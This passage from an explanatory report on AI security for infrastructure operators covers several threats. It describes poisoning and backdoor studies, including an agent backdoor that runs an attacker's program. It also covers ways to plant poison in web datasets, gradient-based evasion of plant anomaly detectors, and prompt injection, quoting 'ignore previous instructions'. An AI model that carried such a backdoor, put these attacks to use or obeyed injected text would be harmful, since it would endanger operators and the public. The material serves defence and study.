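| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

If the success of an attack depended on the share of poisoned documents in the training set, an attacker would have to plant more of them in proportion to the set's size, and a hypothetical set of 15 trillion tokens would require more than 300,000. If it depends on their number, the attacker needs no more documents for a larger set and has more web pages to put them on.

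A fixed count also makes defence harder. If ordinary documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest training set in the study held about 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million was poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one. A filter that removed 99 per cent of the poisoned documents would do better, but an attacker could respond by planting 25,000 instead of 250.

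The team found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the success rate above 80 per cent, whether the whole set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. However, changing the learning rate moved the number needed for that success rate from 20 to 90.

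These results do not show that 250 web pages could sabotage a commercial model. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, the largest model was small by current standards, and the team did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product). In a simulation, they trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. This test favoured the defence because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against.

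The experiments also covered only language models. They do not show how many false readings would corrupt a pump model trained on sensor data, and fewer than 250 poisoned records could still do harm.

### Getting poison into a web-scale dataset

An attacker still has to get the poisoned documents into the training set. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described two ways to do this and said they knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset.

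One method exploits datasets that consist of a list of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the content. Some of the domains expire after the list is published, and anyone can buy an expired domain and change what it serves. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01 per cent, or roughly 40,000, of the about 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, they could have controlled a share of the images in each of ten datasets, ranging from at least 0.02 per cent in one to at least 0.79 per cent in another.

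The other method targets Wikipedia, which regularly publishes a snapshot of all its articles. The snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out when it will reach an article and make a malicious edit just beforehand. Editors revert vandalism on the live page within minutes on average, but the malicious edit stays in the snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a hash of every item in a list, so that developers could reject content that had changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. But a hash also changes when a website resizes a picture, so developers lose some good data. For Wikipedia, they suggested visiting articles in random order or delaying new edits until moderators have had time to check them.

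More recent work looks at public comment sections, which an attacker can use without buying anything. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They worked with saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and inserted the comments into these copies, not into live websites. About 3.4 per cent of pages had a comment section, 71.9 per cent of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters that developers use to remove low-quality pages. The overall chance is the product:

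0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Their estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is, since it treats every page with a comment section as open, but some sites require a login or delete spam.

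This figure also should not be combined directly with the 250 documents in the earlier study, because the inserted comments averaged about 38 words and the documents that Souly and colleagues used were many times longer. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, such as that one company's products are safer than a rival's. Comment sections therefore look better suited to planting biased claims in a model than to planting a gibberish backdoor.

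### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Graf and colleagues also trained models on small amounts of planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models learned the preference, but fine-tuning on clean data weakened it. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion, kept less than 15 per cent.

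In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used a clean process to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice when it met a trigger.

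When the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur in ordinary work, the backdoor succeeded on 13.1 per cent of test requests in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent in the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent in the one with 4 billion. The team counted a success if the agent ran the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt was lower. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5 per cent.

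A buyer who tested the poisoned agents only on ordinary tasks would have had no reason to suspect them. Without a trigger, the agents never ran the command on standard command-line tasks, and they ran it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts on a second set of tasks. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for a clean one.

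Hu and colleagues say the backdoors in the 2025 study survived later training, but Souly and colleagues, who ran that study, say they did not. The 2026 experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that a pretraining backdoor can reach a finished product. But it does not show that a few hundred documents are enough. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, there were about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time, based on a single training run.

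Larger models kept more of the backdoor in one experiment but less of the planted opinion in the other. The two teams taught different behaviours and measured them differently, so neither result is enough to predict what would happen in a commercial model, which may be hundreds of times larger.

### Tampered models, files and libraries

A model that a company downloads may already contain a backdoor. Anyone can fine-tune a backdoor into an open model and upload the result under a plausible name. The fine-tuning results suggest that this could take fewer than a hundred poisoned examples. The uploader also controls the whole training process, so the poisoned data does not have to get past a filter.

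A model file can also contain malicious code. Many developers have saved model weights with pickle, a Python file format that stores instructions for rebuilding the saved data. The program that opens the file carries out these instructions, so an attacker can hide a command among them that runs as soon as an engineer loads the model. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the numerical weights and a description of how to arrange them. This removes the risk of hidden commands, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

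Attackers have a third way in through the software libraries AI systems depend on. In December 2022 an attacker targeted PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for training and running models. PyTorch's nightly test version needed a package named torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public store of Python software, and the standard installer gave the public copy priority.

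People who installed the Linux test version in this way between 25 and 30 December received the attacker's package, which could collect files and login keys from their machines and send them out. The PyTorch project told users to uninstall it and renamed the genuine package. The attack did not affect the stable version of PyTorch.

There is no sign that the attacker poisoned any models, but code running on a developer's machine could have altered training data or weights. This was a conventional software attack, and standard security measures would have helped. Sotiropoulos recommends that organisations take components only from approved sources, keep an internal copy of the packages they use, and verify each file with a checksum (a hash used to detect changes). A company that had recorded the checksum of the genuine torchtriton package and required downloads to match it would have rejected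 the fake one.

### What the provisions catch and miss

ETSI spreads its answers to poisoning and tampering across several principles of EN 304 223. The table gives the provision numbers in the standard.

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Records of where public training data came from (5.2.4-2) | Data from a source that someone later reports as poisoned | Poison that nobody has reported |
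| Hashes for model components (5.2.4-1.2) | A file that someone altered after the Developer hashed it | Poison that was in the model before then |
| Checks on suppliers and components (5.1.2-4, 5.1.2-7, 5.2.3-1) | Careless suppliers and unapproved or known-bad components | Poison that the supplier has not noticed |
| Evaluation before release and use (5.2.5-1, 5.2.5-2, 5.2.3-3) | General degradation, and backdoors whose trigger the testers try | Backdoors with an unknown trigger |
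| Restricted access to training data (5.2.1-4, 5.2.2-3) | Intruders, and staff without permission | Poison on the public web, and insiders with permission |
| Checks and sanitisation of data (5.2.1-4.1) | Malformed or obviously suspicious records | False records that look plausible |
| Log analysis and performance monitoring (5.4.2-2, 5.4.2-4) | Changes in behaviour after an update | A backdoor that nobody has triggered yet |
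| Restoring a known good state (5.2.1-3.1) | A poisoned update, which the operator can reverse | Poison older than the oldest backup |

An attacker who controls a download page can replace both the file and its hash, so a matching hash from that page is not proof that the file is genuine. The water company should obtain the hash through a separate channel or check a digital signature.

ETSI explicitly requires hashes for model components but not for training data. However, its broader requirement to "track, authenticate, manage version control and secure" AI assets could cover the dataset hashes that Carlini and colleagues proposed.

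Provenance records are most useful when they include the date the data was copied, which ETSI recommends but does not require. If Wikipedia's editors report a malicious edit, a Developer that knows when it copied the page can check whether its copy contains the edit. The records would help less against 190,000 comments on unrelated websites, since each report would expose only one page. Graf and colleagues warn that a Developer that finds poisoned data may still have to retrain the model from scratch, which a water company using someone else's model cannot do.

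Evaluators cannot test every possible trigger. There are about 141 trillion possible triggers of ten lower-case letters, and testing 1,000 per second would take about 4,500 years. Evaluators also cannot rely on near misses to guide them, because Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models usually behaved normally when given a similar but incorrect trigger. Researchers have developed methods for reconstructing triggers, flagging unusual inputs and finding suspicious patterns inside a model, but none is reliable, and ETSI does not require any of them. Methods that look for unusual text would also have difficulty detecting a trigger as ordinary as a file path.

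Restricting access is probably the best defence for the pump company's own sensor archive, because few people need to write to it and the company can record every change. Restricting access does not protect a language model trained on the public web, and ETSI's standard exempts publicly available data from its rule that training data stay in the development environment. An operator that follows the standard can therefore protect a predictive model trained on its own data much better than a language model it buys.

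Operators need a way to keep working when prevention fails. In one example from Sotiropoulos's guide, a company sees a 20 per cent jump in fraud signals, isolates its recent training data, finds skewed entries and returns to an earlier model. He also suggests using manual processes to keep a service running in the meantime. A backdoor might give no such warning, and if it had been in the pump model for two years, every backup might contain it. Sotiropoulos accepts that an organisation may then have to train a new model.

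Hu and colleagues consider monitoring an agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data. They suggest isolating the agent, limiting its permissions and requiring a person to confirm risky commands. These controls do not depend on finding a backdoor's trigger, so the Code's existing requirement to limit permissions helps against backdoors as well as prompt injection.

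## Adversarial inputs to predictive models

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Sotiropoulos calls this an "evasion attack" and notes that the underlying model stays the same. An attacker who cannot reach the model's training data or files may still be able to change the data it receives in use, so clean training data and a securely stored weights file do not protect against this kind of attack.

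The models most used on physical infrastructure are predictive and work on measurements or images, so attacks on them differ from the text-based attacks on language models. A classifier puts each input in a category, such as "worn" or "sound" for a pump. A forecaster predicts a quantity, such as the next day's solar output. An anomaly detector learns how a plant normally behaves and raises an alarm when the readings look different. An attacker might want the classifier to label a failing bearing "sound", the forecaster to overestimate solar output, or the detector to raise no alarm while a tank overflows.

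### How small changes add up

Suppose the water company's pump model is linear, which means that it multiplies each of 100 measurements by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Each of the 100 measurements runs from 0 to 1, each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the model classifies a pump as worn if its score is above zero. An attacker lowers every measurement that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises the rest by 0.05. Each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so all 100 reduce it by 0.5. A worn pump that scored 0.3 now scores −0.2 and is classified as sound, although each measurement has changed by only a twentieth of its range.

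Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.1 × 0.05 × √100 = 0.05, a tenth as much. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary sensor noise and still fail against an attacker.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that if a model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can move the score by εmn. The effect grows with the number of inputs, so image models, which take thousands of pixels as input, are especially vulnerable.

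A neural network does not have one fixed weight per input, but an attacker who has the network can calculate which way to move each input:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

L is the model's error on the correct answer, and ∇L is the direction in which changing the input x increases that error fastest. The sign function keeps only whether each component of ∇L is positive or negative, and ε sets the size of the change. Training applies nearly the same calculation to the weights to reduce the error.

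Goodfellow and colleagues tested this attack on a network that read handwritten digits, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.25 (ε) on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network misread 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with average confidence of 97.6 per cent in those wrong answers. People could still read the digits. Much smaller changes work on photographs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, reports error rates of around 63 to 69 per cent on a large photograph collection, whether each pixel changed by 2 or 32 brightness steps out of 255.

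Researchers disagree about why the formula works so well. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave almost like linear models, so small changes to the input add up as they would in a linear model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks were less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The disagreement matters for defence because making networks less linear may not fix the problem if linearity did not cause it.

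### What the attacker knows and can reach

The gradient formula requires the model's weights. An insider or someone who has stolen the file might have them, and if a supplier has built its product on an open model, outsiders already have most of them.

An attacker without the weights may be able to query the model and observe its answers, or to train a substitute model and design inputs that fool it. Inputs that fool one model often fool another. In the digit experiments, a network misread 40.9 per cent of the images designed to fool a differently trained network. Querying is harder in a plant, because each failed attempt to fool an anomaly detector could raise an alarm.

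An attacker's control also depends on whether they change data or a physical object. Someone with access to a plant's network can replace a sensor's reading with any number, to any precision. Someone who can only warm a temperature sensor or put something in front of a camera has much less control, and would find it very difficult to move 100 measurements by exactly 0.05 each, in the right directions, while conditions in the plant keep changing.

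Altering a sensor's readings in transit and manipulating the conditions it measures require different defences. If sensors sign their readings cryptographically, the receiver can detect whether someone altered them in transit. Signing does not help if someone warms a temperature sensor, because the sensor will sign the misleading reading. Many industrial devices are also decades old and cannot sign their readings.

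### Experiments on water testbeds

*Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested digital changes to data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use for security experiments. SWaT records the state of 51 sensors and actuators (valves and pumps) every second. The team trained a neural network on seven days of normal operation and tested it on four days that included 36 attacks. The network predicts the plant's next state from the previous 12 seconds, and the detector raises an alarm when the differences between the predicted and actual states add up to more than a threshold.

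The researchers assumed that the attacker was an insider who knew everything about the detector and could alter the data passing between the equipment and its controllers.

| Change to the data | Accuracy | Recall (share of attack records detected) | Precision (share of alarms that were genuine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.40% | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Sensor readings, by 1% | 52.38% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Sensor readings, by 10% | 48.78% | 0.58 | 0.65 |
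| Sensor readings, by 10%, and actuator states | 28.84% | 0.84 | 0.12 |

Changing the sensor readings by 1 per cent made the detector about as accurate as a coin toss and hid many real attacks. The lower accuracy of 28.84 per cent was due to false alarms, which made up nearly nine in ten of the detector's alarms. The detector still caught 84 per cent of the attack records. False alarms do not hide attacks, but they may lead staff to ignore alarms.

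Evidence of concealment was weaker on a second testbed, Water Distribution (WADI), where the 1 per cent change reduced recall only from 0.70 to 0.65.

SWaT also has simple rule checkers, one of which requires an inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after a tank's level falls to 500 millimetres. The checkers caught 88.12 per cent of the attacks that changed both sensor and actuator data. The researchers then adjusted the attacks to satisfy the rules, without knowing them, and the detector's accuracy fell to 39.56 per cent. Its recall was still 0.76, so again the main effect was false alarms. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the testbeds are smaller than industrial plants and that they did not investigate whether an attacker could use the evasion to break the system. A real plant may also have engineering fallbacks that do not depend on the detector.

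An attacker may succeed with less knowledge. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied attackers who wanted only to hide an attack already under way at WADI. They tested a different detector, which had a recall of 0.68 on the original data. An attacker who knew the detector and controlled the readings from one of the plant's controllers cut its recall to 0.12. An attacker with the same access who knew only that the plant used some form of deep learning, and never queried the detector, cut it to 0.36.

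Replaying old readings from that one controller barely helped the attacker. Recall stayed at 0.64 because the old readings did not match the current ones from the rest of the plant. When the attacker could replay every reading, recall fell to 0.07. An operator therefore gains some protection by keeping its controllers separate, so that an intruder who takes over one cannot alter readings from the others. However, the best-informed attacker in this study needed only one controller.

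Erba and colleagues also ran their attacks live on the testbed, with an attacker who could alter all the readings. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when the attacker did not conceal them, and none when the attacker did. The two studies are good evidence that this kind of detector is fragile once an intruder is inside the control network, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who is still outside it.

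### Adversarial training and its cost

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates altered inputs during training and teaches the model the correct answer for each. The developer tries to minimise the model's error on the worst change an attacker could make within a limit ε, rather than its average error on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to reduce the error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. The network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4 per cent, so a user could not have relied on low confidence to spot them.

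Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with conventionally trained ones of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained classifiers were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. When the designs matched exactly, the gap was 4 to 14 points.

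The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, classified 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. The best conventional model scored 99.5 per cent on unaltered images. Even if the conventional model failed on every altered image, the robust model would get more answers right overall only if attackers had altered more than about 7 per cent of the images.

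Attacks on a water company are surely much rarer than that, so the case for adversarial training depends on how much more harm a successful attack does than an ordinary mistake. The difference could be very large for a detector that protects a treatment plant. For a model that schedules pump maintenance, the company might do better to skip adversarial training and keep the accuracy it would lose.

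Training a model against larger input changes does not necessarily protect it much better. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), using a stronger simulated attacker during training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 82.1 to 77.6 per cent, but raised accuracy under attack only from 50.7 to 50.9 per cent.

The evidence from infrastructure data is mixed. Jia and colleagues trained separate models to recognise altered data. On SWaT, a neural network that had learned to spot 10 per cent changes to sensor readings did no better than chance on 1 per cent changes, although several of their models did much better on WADI. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector trained with adversarial samples reached 95 per cent accuracy on real SWaT attacks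 absent from its training data. That is encouraging, but recorded attacks do not adapt to a new detector as a determined attacker would.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model will withstand attacks. A developer can report that known attacks failed, but researchers have later broken many defences with stronger ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved such a guarantee for a defence that works with any classifier in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

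Instead of classifying an input once, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most copies still get the same answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than R can then alter the result:

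R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

R limits the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input. In the pump example, moving 100 measurements by 0.05 each gives √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5, which is less than 0.64, so the attack could not change the answer. Moving each by 0.07 gives 0.7, which is outside the guarantee. Changing a single reading by 0.7 is also outside it, and an intruder who controls that sensor's data could easily do this.

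The guarantee is only that the answer will not change, even if it is wrong. Because the system estimates the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with very high probability, not certainty. The theorem covers classifiers, including a detector that chooses between "normal" and "attack", but not a forecasting model that outputs a number.

Guaranteeing a larger radius requires more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and for which no change within the radius can alter the label.

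| Noise (σ) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

A radius of 1.0 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each. Photographs can tolerate a lot of noise because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Smoothing would probably work less well on plant data, since σ = 0.5 is half the range of a sensor scaled from 0 to 1, and that much noise could easily hide the fault the model is supposed to find.

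### What the standard asks for

ETSI EN 304 223 does not require either defence. It does require systems to withstand adversarial attacks, and its definition of these clearly includes evasion. However, its example attacks for threat modelling omit evasion, so a company that worked only from those examples could overlook it.

Testing is more useful against adversarial inputs than against backdoors, because anyone with the model can generate adversarial inputs using the gradient formula, whereas testers usually cannot guess a backdoor's trigger. The standard requires security tests but does not require them to include adversarial inputs. Sotiropoulos recommends designing a specific test case for each security control, and adversarial inputs could be added to these test cases. Even if a test finds no successful attack, one may still exist.

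The standard also requires organisations to check a model's inputs. The SWaT rule checkers show how effective simple checks can be, at least against an attacker who has not planned for them. They take little compute and do not reduce the model's accuracy. But a check that each reading lies within its normal range would not catch a 1 per cent change to most readings.

The standard gives query limits on an API as an example of a control. These limits would slow an attacker who needs many queries, but would not affect someone who already has the model's weights, or the attacker in Erba and colleagues' study, who made no queries.

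Monitoring, which the standard mostly recommends rather than requires, would probably reveal a surge in false alarms. It is much less likely to reveal a well-concealed attack, because the altered readings also look normal in the logs. Detectors miss many attacks even when the attacker doesn't try to evade them. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a detector with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI. Three of the 15 attacks in the WADI data change readings by less than the plant's normal random variation, which limits any detector that learns only from normal operation.

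### Whether the standard should set a robustness level

The term "withstand" is imprecise because ETSI does not specify how large a change a model must tolerate, how much accuracy it may lose, or how much the attacker is assumed to know. A supplier could claim conformity whether its detector fails after a 1 per cent change or survives a 10 per cent change.

A baseline for all AI systems cannot set a single numerical threshold for robustness. A limit of 8 brightness steps on changes to each pixel makes sense for photographs but cannot be applied to water pressure readings. Even among image classifiers, researchers use different limits for different datasets. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) suggests that developers define the conditions in which each system must be robust and what level is sufficient. It accepts that they can argue that adversarial attacks are not relevant to some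 uses. A high universal threshold could also force operators to give up accuracy in systems that nobody is likely to attack.

EU lawmakers faced the same difficulty. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness and leaves the detail to technical standards. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) accepts that this suits a law covering all kinds of AI, but finds the robustness provisions not specific enough. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the requirement into checks for an assessor. One check is whether anyone has carried out adversarial testing, which an assessor can answer without knowing how well the system performed.

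A general standard cannot set a universal number, but that does not explain why ETSI lets developers omit their own. The standard could require each developer to report which changes it tested, how large they were, what the simulated attacker knew, and how performance changed. This requirement would work equally well for photographs and pressure readings. The nearest existing provision recommends that a developer's documentation include "potential failure modes", which could cover these results but does not mention them.

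Until the standard goes further, a water company can ask for the figures in its contract. It could, for example, require a detector to catch at least 80 per cent of a set of recorded attacks when a tester who knows the model can alter all the readings from any one controller. The detector that Erba and colleagues tested would have fallen far short of that threshold.

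## Prompt injection and AI agents

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model treats as an instruction. A sentence in plain English may be enough to fool the model, whereas an attacker trying to fool a pump detector has to work out which readings to change and by how much. Prompt injection is indirect when someone hides the text in a document, web page or email that the model will read, which requires no access to the AI system.

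### Why a language model mixes up instructions and data

Suppose an engineer at the water company asks the maintenance assistant how to replace a seal on a pump. A program builds the prompt by joining the company's standing instructions, the engineer's question and a page from the supplier's manual. The page includes the sentence "Close all open work orders on the pump before fitting the seal." The supplier wrote this for human engineers and meant no harm. But the assistant can close work orders, so it may close them all, including one for a cracked casing.

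The model receives the prompt as a single sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₙ, and computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The program adds one likely token to the sequence and repeats the calculation. A command to a tool is also a sequence of tokens, in a format that the program recognises and carries out. Every token in the prompt can make that command more or less likely, whoever wrote it. The developer can put labels around the manual's text, but the labels are tokens too, and only training makes the model treat the labelled text differently.

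The developer can't simply train the model to ignore instructions in documents, because a manual is mostly instructions and the engineer wants the assistant to use them. The model has to distinguish sentences it should report from sentences it should act on, and an attacker tries to write one that it will misclassify.

### The comparison with SQL injection

In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warned security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, a familiar attack on databases through web forms. SQL is the language of database commands, and programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately.

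A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. David C lists three approaches that researchers are trying: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise genuine instructions, and marking which parts of a prompt are data. He argues that all three impose a distinction on a technology that does not inherently make it, so prompt injection may never be fully removed in the way that SQL injection can be.

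David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who has fewer. The maintenance assistant would be the deputy, since it has the engineer's power to close work orders, and whoever wrote the manual would be the person without that power. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C says that designers using a language model should assume the trick will sometimes work and limit the damage. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

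David C hedges this argument because it describes how current models work and doesn't prove that no future model could do better. The practical advice still holds, since an operator choosing a product now has to choose among current models. He also worries that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites whose owners had done little about the risk, and it took about a decade of breaches to produce better habits. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software at a similar stage of understanding.

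### How well the defences work

Published success rates for prompt injection depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Microsoft researchers (Hines and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of marking untrusted text in prompts to OpenAI's GPT models. The marking cut the success rate of their attacks from more than 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

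*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported much worse results for defenders when attackers could adapt to each defence. It tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules). The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Both studies used models that are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current products. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks will probably hold up better, and many defences against adversarial images also failed once attackers adapted to them.

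Even a good filter is weak against an attacker who can keep trying. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can reword them endlessly. He advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

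### How the risk grows with access

An AI agent acts through tools, so the worst result of a prompt injection is roughly what an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The NCSC calls everything an agent can touch, directly or indirectly, its "blast radius".

| What the assistant can do | What an injected instruction could cause |
|---|---|
| Write answers to an engineer | Bad advice, which the engineer may or may not notice |
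| Read company files and fetch web pages | A leak of the files |
| Open and cancel repair orders | A worn pump that nobody repairs |
| Run commands on the company's servers | Almost anything that the server account permits |

The leak in the second row can happen even if the agent has no permission to write anything, as Heaton (2026) points out in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, a commentary for smaller firms. The agent only needs to be able to see private information, read outside content and make outgoing connections, because a request for a web page can itself carry information out. This leak is easy to overlook because an assistant that can only read seems safe.

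### Controls that limit the damage

In May 2026 the NCSC and agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value, before choosing an agent. On 20 August the NCSC published its own, more practical advice. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that this advice is interim and that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

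The NCSC's August advice starts with how much autonomy an agent needs. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the fullest account, describes a range from agents that only make suggestions to agents that take decisions in live systems with little or no human involvement. The NCSC also warns organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards, which an attacker may bypass.

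**Least privilege** means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The NCSC recommends giving each agent a unique identity, separate from any human user's, and credentials (keys and login sessions) that expire as soon as practical. A separate program can add the credentials to the agent's requests so the agent never receives them.

David C goes further and endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A supplier cannot cancel the water company's repair orders, so the assistant should not be able to cancel them while it is reading the supplier's manual. The rule is attractively simple, but it makes the assistant less useful, since much of its value comes from reading the manual and then acting on it.

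Separating untrusted content from the part of the system that makes decisions can recover some of that usefulness. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, describes a system with two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted documents but cannot call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break the rules for data from that source.

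On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks such as handling email and bank payments, this system completed 77 per cent of tasks with a security guarantee, a modest drop from the 84 per cent completed by an undefended system. The guarantee covers the system's actions but not the truth of what the model reads, so a false bearing tolerance in the manual would still reach the engineer.

**Human approval** suits actions that are hard to reverse. The NCSC distinguishes between people approving each action beforehand (human in the loop), people watching and able to intervene (human on the loop), and no human review (human out of the loop). The water company's assistant might open repair orders without approval, since an unnecessary one wastes only an engineer's time, but need approval to cancel one.

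Engineers need accurate information to decide whether to approve a cancellation. If the assistant writes the explanation for the cancellation, an injected instruction can shape that explanation too. The approval screen should therefore take the pump's number, fault and latest readings directly from the company's records. The company should also keep requests rare, because an engineer who approves 200 a day will soon stop reading them.

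**Sandboxing** means running the agent in a contained environment that controls what it can reach. The NCSC advises organisations to do this always, to deny network connections by default and then to allow only the necessary ones. It sets out four levels of network restriction, which Heaton lists:

1. The agent has unrestricted internet access.
2. The agent can reach only destinations on an approved list.
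3. The agent can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. The agent has no external access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

An agent limited to the approved list at level 2 could still leak data through an approved site if outsiders can read what it posts there, so Heaton's claim that the list "closes the leak route" is a little too strong. Level 4 removes this route, but the company must then run its own model and download the manuals in advance. The NCSC describes a similar range for computing hardware, ending with dedicated machines. It recommends several layers of isolation, because an agent may find and exploit a weakness in any one of them.

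**Logging** should cover the agent's inputs, outputs and tool use, as well as the sandbox's network traffic, and the NCSC wants the logs to be unalterable where possible. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to make an injection work. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more staff can monitor them, before extending them to nights and weekends.

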